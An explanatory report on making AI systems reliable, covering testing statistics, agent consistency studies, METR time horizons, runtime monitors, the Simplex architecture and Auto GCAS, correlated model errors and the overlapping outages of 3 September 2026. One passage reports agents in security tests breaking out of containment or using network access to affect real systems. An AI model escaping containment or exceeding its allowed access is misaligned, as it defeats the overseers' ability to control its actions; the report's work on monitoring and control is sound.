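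Engineers can also conclude more from a small test if they have prior evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows for. Suppose they have good reason to be 90 percent sure that a piece of software contains no fault, and think that if it does have one, it will fail on 1 percent of calls. After 300 clean calls, the probability of a fault falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. Most of their confidence came from before the test, so the result depends on how good their reasons were for being 90 percent sure. They might have good reasons for trusting the few lines of code that check whether a caller is within 200 metres of a crash, because they can read each line or even prove the code correct. It is hard to see what would justify the same confidence in a large language model, whose developers can't inspect its behaviour that way.

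For most organisations, it is more practical to limit what the system may do, so that they need less reliability from it. The call tool might be allowed to move a caller down the queue but never to end a call, so that its worst mistake would be a delay. Pan and colleagues want separate software, which an agent can't switch off or alter, to check every action against a list of permissions. They would also require human approval for irreversible actions until field use had shown that the controls work. Rabanser and colleagues raise the related idea of wrapping an agent in a small component that engineers can verify, which could enforce a rule such as never deleting files outside the agent's working folder.

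Adding a second check can greatly reduce the testing needed. If the tool wrongly sets aside 1 percent of urgent calls, and a second check misses one in a thousand of those, the centre loses one urgent call in 100,000. Showing this by testing the tool and the check separately takes about 3,300 error-free trials, while testing them together would take 300,000. But the second check must be tested on the kinds of mistake the tool really makes, because a call that misleads the tool may well mislead the check too. Fixed rules also work best for actions that a rule can identify. Software can easily block a refund above $500, but it can't easily detect that a caller is having a stroke when the tool has taken the caller for another witness to the crash.

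### Why average accuracy misleads

So far, each trial has been a single decision. An agent that changes a flight booking or updates a benefits claim takes many steps, and one wrong step can make the whole task fail. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 steps of a task will succeed about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). To complete 95 percent of 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get 99.74 percent of its steps right.

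The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or it may base every later step on it. Even an exact figure for average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how many tasks will succeed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 20 steps each and gets 100 of the 2,000 steps wrong, so its average accuracy is 95 percent per step. If any wrong step makes a task fail, the agent completes 95 tasks when all the wrong steps fall in the same five tasks, and none when one falls in each task.

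Averages over repeated attempts can also mislead. An agent that succeeds on 60 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 99 percent of the time, but on all five only 8 percent of the time. The 99 percent figure matters to a programmer who can check five drafts and keep the best one, while the 8 percent figure matters to an airline whose customers each get one attempt.

### How consistently AI agents work

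Rabanser and colleagues designed their study to examine what these averages leave out. They ran 15 models: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings) and GPT-5.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash; and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The oldest dates from March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

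The team tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, the team used the airline tasks, in which the agent helps simulated customers book, change or cancel flights. The test checks whether the airline's database is correct afterwards. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

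The team ran every task five times under identical conditions to measure consistency. In one of their examples, an airline agent gets the same refund request five times and approves it three times. The share of approvals, p, is 0.6, so the consistency score for the task, (2p − 1)², is 0.04. Four matching results out of five would score 0.36, and five would score 1.

All the models had low consistency by this measure, and newer ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Five runs give only a rough measurement. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because chance alone sometimes produces four or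 five matching results.

To measure robustness, they used GPT-4o to reword each instruction five times, with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. They also changed the format of dates and field names, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 percent of the agents' calls to their tools. Most models still performed well with the faults and the new formats. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA, and the effect varied widely between models. The faults may have had less effect because they were fairly mild. In the published procedure, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. By those probabilities, only about 2 percent of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

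An agent is predictable if its confidence ratings show when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models, particularly Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones, meaning that about 80 percent of the tasks they rated at 80 succeeded. Their ability to tell their successes from their failures mostly improved on τ-bench, but there was no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A call-centre tool that gave every decision a confidence of 90 percent and was right 90 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor couldn't use its ratings to choose which calls to check.

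To assess safety, the team used GPT-4o to search the records of each run for broken rules, such as opening a customer's account without checking who was asking. The newest models broke far fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. The team kept safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average.

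That overall score rose slightly over two years of model releases, mainly because of gains on τ-bench. Scores barely improved on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model to judge safety. The weights in the overall score are a matter of choice. They also ran the models at a "temperature" of zero where they could. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and agents in ordinary use often run at a higher setting, so they may be less consistent.

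The small number of airline tasks also limits what the test can show. An agent that completed all 26 could still have a failure rate of up to about 11 percent, and running each task five times doesn't give 130 independent tasks. The team doesn't present its scores as reliability in the engineers' sense, because a general-purpose agent may meet any web page or request, and nobody can specify the mix of tasks over which to calculate a failure rate. An organisation that uses AI for a narrow job can specify that mix more easily. For example, a call centre can say quite precisely what calls its tool will get.

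A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so some people argue that consistency will stop mattering as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at the limit, and that current models are far from it. Under the formula, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts has a consistency score of at least 0.64, and one that succeeds on 99 percent scores at least 0.96. So on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, their scores will be high whatever else is true of them. The remaining failures will be rare, and finding them takes thousands of runs rather than five.

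Much stronger models have come out since May 2026, but the evidence on them is of a different kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general capability. A high benchmark score may therefore not mean that a model can do useful work to that standard, but the study doesn't show whether the newest models have become more consistent from one run to the next.

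### Task lengths at 50 and 80 percent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts capability and reliability on the same scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

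Reading the same curve at an 80 percent success rate gives a much shorter task. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), puts its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of more than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first estimates in February 2026 were 14 and a half hours at 50 percent and 63 minutes at 80 percent, a factor of about 14.

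That second gap is much less certain. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and two days later *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50 percent figure at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because too few of the tasks were hard enough to test the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, even after METR (2026) had roughly doubled the number of tasks that long, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

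In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

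METR finds that the 80 percent horizon has grown at about the same pace as the 50 percent one. If both double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for the original plot, and the gap between them is as large as GPT-5's, it takes about ten months for a later model to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that the earlier one completed half the time. This is compatible with the seemingly less hopeful results of Rabanser and colleagues. Better models succeed more often on tasks of a given length, but the Rabanser study counts that improvement as accuracy and tries to measure consistency separately.

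A 50 percent horizon is also an average, which can obscure how consistently a model performs on individual tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact lengths deserve some caution. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but barely changes the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon falls in that range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. The tests also use software tasks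 with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, so a hospital or benefits office can't use the lengths as a guide to its own tasks.

Few organisations would be happy with a system that fails one time in five, so a 99 percent horizon would be more useful to them. If GPT-5's curve kept the same shape, its 99 percent horizon would be about 30 seconds of human work, but Fithian's results are a good reason not to trust the curve that far. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of one length without a failure to support a claim of 99 percent reliability, and the suite behind these figures has only 228 tasks of all lengths.

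## Detecting failure and switching to a safe state

Even a well-tested AI system will sometimes fail in use, and somebody has to notice when it does. An outage is easy to notice because callers hear nothing, and staff start the continuity plan within minutes. A silent failure is harder to notice because the system keeps processing work. If the New Orleans tool began to treat stroke calls as repeat reports of a crash, the operators would see a shorter queue and might think the tool was working well.

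The harm from a silent failure grows until someone finds it. Suppose a tool handles 100 calls a day and a fault makes it wrongly set aside one in 50. After three weeks it has set aside 42 calls from people who needed help, and staff have to search 2,100 calls to find them. After an outage, staff don't need to search, because every call that came in while the tool was down went unanswered. A warning system may also fail silently. Before the 2003 blackout, the alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped and the operators didn't know.

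### Ways to catch a silent failure

Checks on inputs usually take the fewest resources. Software compares incoming data with the data used in testing, and raises an alert if, say, the location data disappears or the share of calls in Spanish doubles. This can reveal drift, a change over time in inputs or surroundings that makes a model less accurate, before many outputs go wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple checks from aviation. A component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that it is still running, and a "reasonableness check" confirms that incoming numbers fall within a plausible range. Neither would catch the error if a phone reported a plausible position on the wrong side of the 200-metre line.

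Input checks can also flag ordinary bursts of similar cases as drift. Many statistical tests assume that each case is independent of the last, but Pan and colleagues warn that this is often untrue of live data. A crash produces dozens of similar calls within minutes, which would set off a badly designed drift alarm every time.

Checks on outputs work best when a right answer is hard to produce but easy to recognise. The computer scientist Lui Sha's paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but a few lines of code can confirm that every item in its output is in order. Most AI outputs have no such test, so software can only check whether an answer is plausible, for example whether a refund exceeds the price of the ticket or whether a cited report exists.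 The second check would have caught the nonexistent references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, but it wouldn't catch a real reference attached to a false claim.

A call centre can also insert recordings with known answers among the live calls. Suppose it plays the tool 20 recorded urgent calls a day. If a fault makes the tool mishandle 10 percent of urgent calls, the chance of catching it on the first day is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the fault affects only 1 percent, the centre needs about 300 recordings, or 15 days, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. Known test cases therefore work well for detecting sudden, large faults. The centre has to replace the recordings from time to time and make sure that nobody sends an ambulance in response to one.

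Comparing the tool's decisions with an independent measurement can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to record in advance. The centre could use what ambulance crews found or what the hospital diagnosed. But hospital diagnoses can take days to arrive. Callers the tool wrongly set aside may also never have got an ambulance, so the worst mistakes are the most likely to be missing from the records. To find them, somebody has to listen to a random sample of the calls the tool set aside.

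Tracking human corrections takes little extra work, because staff make them anyway. A sudden rise suggests that something has changed, but a fall is harder to interpret, because either the tool has improved or staff have stopped checking it. The second would be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. Corrections can also be wrong, as when expert panels overruled Google's breast-screening software in 93 cases of cancer. A centre could test its staff by occasionally showing them an output it knows to be wrong and seeing whether they correct it.

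### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the wrong outputs but also flags 2 percent of the correct ones. The monitor misses 10 errors and raises 90 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms are real.

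If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff spend about 174 hours finding 90 errors, or nearly two hours per error. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 96 percent of the time, so tired staff would probably start doing so eventually. People may also turn the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of a collision-avoidance system for fighter jets, one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably get the system turned off.

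Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent would reduce the number of alarms to about 290, of which 31 percent would be real. But a stricter threshold usually misses more errors, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lift door that reopens for nobody wastes a few seconds, so a lift can tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing on a passenger. A fighter jet can tolerate few, because pulling up during an attack ruins its mission.

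A rise in the number of alarms can also show that the system is deteriorating. If 1,000 of its 100,000 outputs became wrong, the original monitor would raise 2,880 alarms instead of 2,090. A supervisor who charted the alarms would see an increase of more than a third, but a clerk who handled them one at a time, and had learned that they were nearly always false, might not notice.

### When stopping is safe

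A system needs a safe response once a failure has been detected. A fail-safe system enters a safe state, a condition in which it causes no harm. A lift that stops between floors with its doors locked inconveniences its passengers but shouldn't injure them. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job despite a failure. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three processors, because it can't stop in mid-air. Graceful degradation means giving up some functions or quality to keep the most important functions running. During the cyber-attack, the universal credit service continued regular payments while its online platform was down.

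Engineers often choose stopping as the safe state. In Simplex, a design for controlling machines safely, the backup controller typically just stops the machine, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Stopping suits a warehouse robot, but an aeroplane needs to fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. Even a car can do harm by stopping. Stalled robotaxis, for example, have blocked traffic.

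The safe state depends on the function as well as the machine. Stopping a pump that delivers morphine may leave a patient in pain, but stopping one that delivers a drug to keep up blood pressure could kill the patient. The safe state can also depend on timing. An AI agent that pays a company's staff can stop harmlessly before the payment run starts. If it stops halfway through, only some staff will have been paid, and restarting from the beginning may pay them twice.

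### The Simplex architecture

Sha published the idea behind Simplex in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

A capable controller that nobody has proved safe runs the machine most of the time, while a simple controller that engineers trust stands by. Before the machine carries out a command from the capable controller, a decision module predicts the state that would result. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

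A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 30 metres per second and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. A car heading for a wall 74 metres away at that speed can no longer brake in time. The module must therefore switch while the car is still in a recoverable state, which is a stricter condition than not having crashed.

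The module also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin from the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change. If the module checks ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks, so the simple controller must start braking at 78 metres. The margin must be larger if the capable controller might accelerate.

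The proof of safety assumes that the car starts in a recoverable state. Every command that the module lets through leads to another recoverable state, and so does every command from the simple controller. The car therefore stays in a recoverable state, however badly the capable controller behaves. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the capable controller without repeating this proof, which is useful when a supplier keeps changing the model. Engineers would still have to test whether the new controller does its job.

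Sha applies the same approach to sorting. The fast program gets a time limit, and a slower program that engineers have proved correct takes over if the fast one runs late or gives a wrong answer. This covers both outages and silent failures. The Boeing 777's flight software works similarly. Its normal controller is sophisticated and new to that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses rules from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

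The guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. It also depends on an accurate model of the machine. If a wet road halves the car's braking power, the car needs 150 metres to stop, and a module that assumed a dry road would switch far too late. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that engineers must check for sensors, power supplies and processors that the two controllers share.

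Designers don't always have to prove the backup safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system is running. If the backup fails to produce a safe new plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the checks. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 fighters flown by neural networks avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

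### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Real F-16s already use Simplex, with a human pilot as the capable but unproven controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is ordinary software that repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

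In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first among their requirements, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it acted with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

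In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to learn what pilots would regard as interference. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. A pilot who was awake and paying attention would already have pulled up by then, so the system would rarely interfere.

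Shapiro reports that test flights ending in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate of at most about 0.18 percent per recovery under conditions like those of the tests. Edwards Air Force Base counts 34 F-16 crashes into the ground, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, before the Air Force introduced the system. Since 2014, Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

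Deciding what counts as a save can be difficult. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force credits the system with three saves of F-22s, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot pulled up after hearing the warning. Although a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and so can't give a success rate, this is a strong record for a backup that rarely intervenes.

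### How far this carries over to AI agents

Auto GCAS relies on a good map of the ground and good equations for how an F-16 moves. Engineers can sometimes provide the equivalents for a robot with learned components, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for such machines. A benefits office has no complete list of the harmful letters a language model might write, and no equation for what a claimant will do after reading one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody designing an agent can list all the ways it might fail. How to adapt ideas like Simplex to such agents "remains an open question", according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026).

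To switch to a safe state while recovery is still possible, an organisation can check before an agent acts whether anyone could put things right afterwards.

Rule-based limits are the closest equivalent to the decision module. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise on running industrial plants, the model writes its proposed action as a structured record. A separate program checks the record against a series of rules and reports the first one it breaks. *ADMITBench* states that this doesn't provide Simplex's formal guarantees. Sha's sorting system suggests another kind of limit. It lets the fast program rearrange items but never add, change or delete them, so the program can't lose data however badly it sorts. Similarly, a benefits office could let an agent mark a record as closed but give it no way to delete one.

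Rules work poorly when safety depends on what an action means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate can enforce an approval procedure exactly, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible is still probabilistic. If bad changes are rare, most of such a gate's alarms can also be false.

Safety checks need to cover what an agent does as well as what it writes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites results from AgentSafetyBench, in which none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent for safety. On average, the agents scored 68 percent for safe content but only 30 percent for safe behaviour. Today's models are much stronger than those tested, but an agent can still write a harmless message while taking a harmful action.

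Pausing an agent works only if the agent can't get around the control. Pan and colleagues cite recent cyber-security tests in which testers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards, and agents broke out of their containment or used the network access they had to affect real systems. When an agent continues past the boundary of its test environment, they class this as a failure of the stopping checks. Staff also need a sensible point at which to pause the agent. The payroll agent could work in small batches and record each payment, so that staff can stop it between batches and see who still needs paying.

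Undoing an action depends on preparation. Even with a safe backup, restoring a whole database erases the legitimate changes made since the last copy. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, but an organisation can hold every email from an agent for ten minutes before sending it, so that a person or a monitor has time to cancel it.

Recovery software can also make a failure worse. *Failure Recovery*, by Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, found that recovery in ordinary cloud services is often faulty and can spread a small failure from machine to machine until the whole service goes down. They recommend that recovery should above all do no harm, which was also the priority of Auto GCAS's designers.

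Handing over to a person is the usual fallback when no simple program can do the work. Auto GCAS has to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds, but a person who takes over a benefits claim from an AI agent must finish it. That takes time and information, which the organisation has to plan for.

### Switching too late, or back and forth

An agent that deletes ten records a second can delete 600 before a monitor that checks once a minute raises an alarm. Agents can also ask for help too late or retry endlessly. Pan and colleagues list both among the ways an agent can fail even when each of its outputs looks plausible.

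Designers should set the deadline for switching by working backwards from the last moment when recovery is possible. Suppose an emergency caller needs to reach an operator within 60 seconds, and a handover takes 40 seconds, including the time to find a free operator and explain the case. The tool must start the handover within 20 seconds, even if one more question might have settled the matter. The New Orleans tool answers only when every operator is busy, so finding a free one could take longer than some callers can wait. No switching rule would solve that problem, so the centre would have to keep an operator in reserve or allow the tool to interrupt a less urgent call.

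Two safeguards may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground and also cross a no-fly boundary. If separate systems handle the two dangers, the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. Similarly, an AI agent might have one rule against sharing medical details and another that requires a full explanation when it hands over an urgent call. Its designers need to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

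If control returns to the main system as soon as the danger passes, the main system may make the same mistake again, and control may keep switching between it and the backup. Engineers call this chatter, and in machines it can wear out moving parts. At a call centre, people might have to repeat their story each time control passes between the tool and an operator.

A latched design prevents this by leaving the backup in control until the system meets a separate condition for switching back. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before the main controller resumes. A call centre could switch to its operators when the tool gets more than 5 percent of sampled calls wrong, and switch back only after the error rate has stayed below 2 percent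 for a day. The tool handles no live calls while the operators are answering them, so the centre would have to measure the tool's error rate by testing it on recordings or running it in parallel with the operators.

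## Why backups fail together and how to make them independent

A backup helps only if it works when the main system doesn't. Suppose the New Orleans tool is down 1 percent of the time, and so is a second tool that the centre keeps in reserve. If the two fail independently, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Suppose one failure in ten comes from something that stops both tools, such as a power cut. These shared failures take both down 0.1 percent of the time. Each tool also fails from separate causes 0.9 percent of the time, and those failures coincide about 0.008 percent of the time. Both tools are therefore down about 0.11 percent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, roughly eleven times as much as if all their failures were independent.

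Engineers call this the beta-factor model. If each of two systems fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures comes from a cause common to both, then both fail with probability of about βp + ((1 − β)p)². For reliable systems, the first term makes up nearly all of the total. A third tool with the same shared cause would lower the centre's figure only from 0.108 percent to 0.100 percent, while halving β would lower it to 0.059 percent. Making one backup more independent is therefore usually better than buying another like it.

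An exact copy of the main software is a good backup if a server breaks, but it has the same faults as the original. In 2023, for example, a single flight plan stopped both the main and backup versions of a British air traffic system, which used ordinary software rather than AI.

### Programs written separately

Having different people write the backup can help avoid this, but their programs may still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without consulting one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 initial tests and was then run on a million random ones. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of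 the million, far more than expected if their failures were independent, and on a few tests eight failed at once. The programmers had often made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of the 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. In the main run, 27 of these programs made no mistakes. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

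Many of the faulty programs had the same error. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than needed to cover them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

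Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote on each answer. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed on an average of 416 tests, and none on more than 419, which suggests that voting removed nearly everything except the shared mistakes. Voting protected against a bad program that had slipped through the entry tests, but it couldn't help when two of the three programs had misread the specification in the same way.

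### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

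Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a customer who bought one to check the other would have had no warning that their mistakes were so similar.

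Random guessing is a low bar for comparison, because people also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares AI models with human forecasters. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on people typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the people answered different questions.

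Shared mistakes limit what a vote among models can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote got 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote.

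Sometimes no model gives the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that every model would fail on only about 2 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

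Figures for pairs of models can be misleading because they don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same four questions. In one case, A and B fail the first question, A and C fail the second, B and C fail the third, and none fails the fourth. In another case, all three fail the first question, and a different model fails each of the other three. In both cases, each model fails two questions and each pair fails together on one. But someone who could recognise a right answer among the models' answers would solve all four questions in the first case and only three in the second.

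### Using one model to check or replace another

A replacement model used during an outage has to run on different equipment from the original, or the same outage may stop it too. It hardly matters whether the two models make the same mistakes. A similar model may even be easier to use, because staff already know its weaknesses.

Silent failures call for a second model that makes different mistakes from the first, wherever it runs. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and the centre compares its answers with those of a second model. If the second model also fails on 50 of those 100 cases, and gives the same wrong answer as the tool in 30 of the 50, the comparison misses those 30 mistakes. If the second model had the same overall error rate as the tool but failed independently, both would be wrong on only about one case in the 10,000.

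A model that marks another's work can also share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies to grade the rest. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. An organisation that uses an old, cheap model to check a new one should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and judge against answers known to be right.

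The call centre could do this by playing its recordings to both tools and counting the calls that both get wrong. But by the 3/n rule, it would need 30,000 recordings without a joint failure to support the claim that both tools fail on at most 0.01 percent of calls. A few hundred recordings can be enough to discover that the tools' errors are strongly correlated, but not to prove that they are independent.

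### The outages of 3 September 2026

A company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT and Grok in reserve would have had trouble with all three on 3 September. Anthropic began investigating errors at 13:26 UTC, according to the copy of its status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic listed seven affected models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, and Anthropic said the incident ended at 16:16. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the errors affected Claude's website, its coding and office tools, and the interface that other companies' software uses to access it.

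Grok's website, apps and programming interface failed at 13:30 and stayed down for about three and a half hours. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reports errors in OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from 14:43 to 16:55. The three incidents overlapped for about an hour and a half, although some Claude models had recovered before the overlap ended. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no incident for that day in Google's records.

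SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed Grok's outage on a failure at its data centre in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company also apologised to partners that rent its computing power, without naming them. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says that Anthropic, a SpaceXAI customer, had agreed to rent all the capacity of the company's Colossus 1 data centre, though Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

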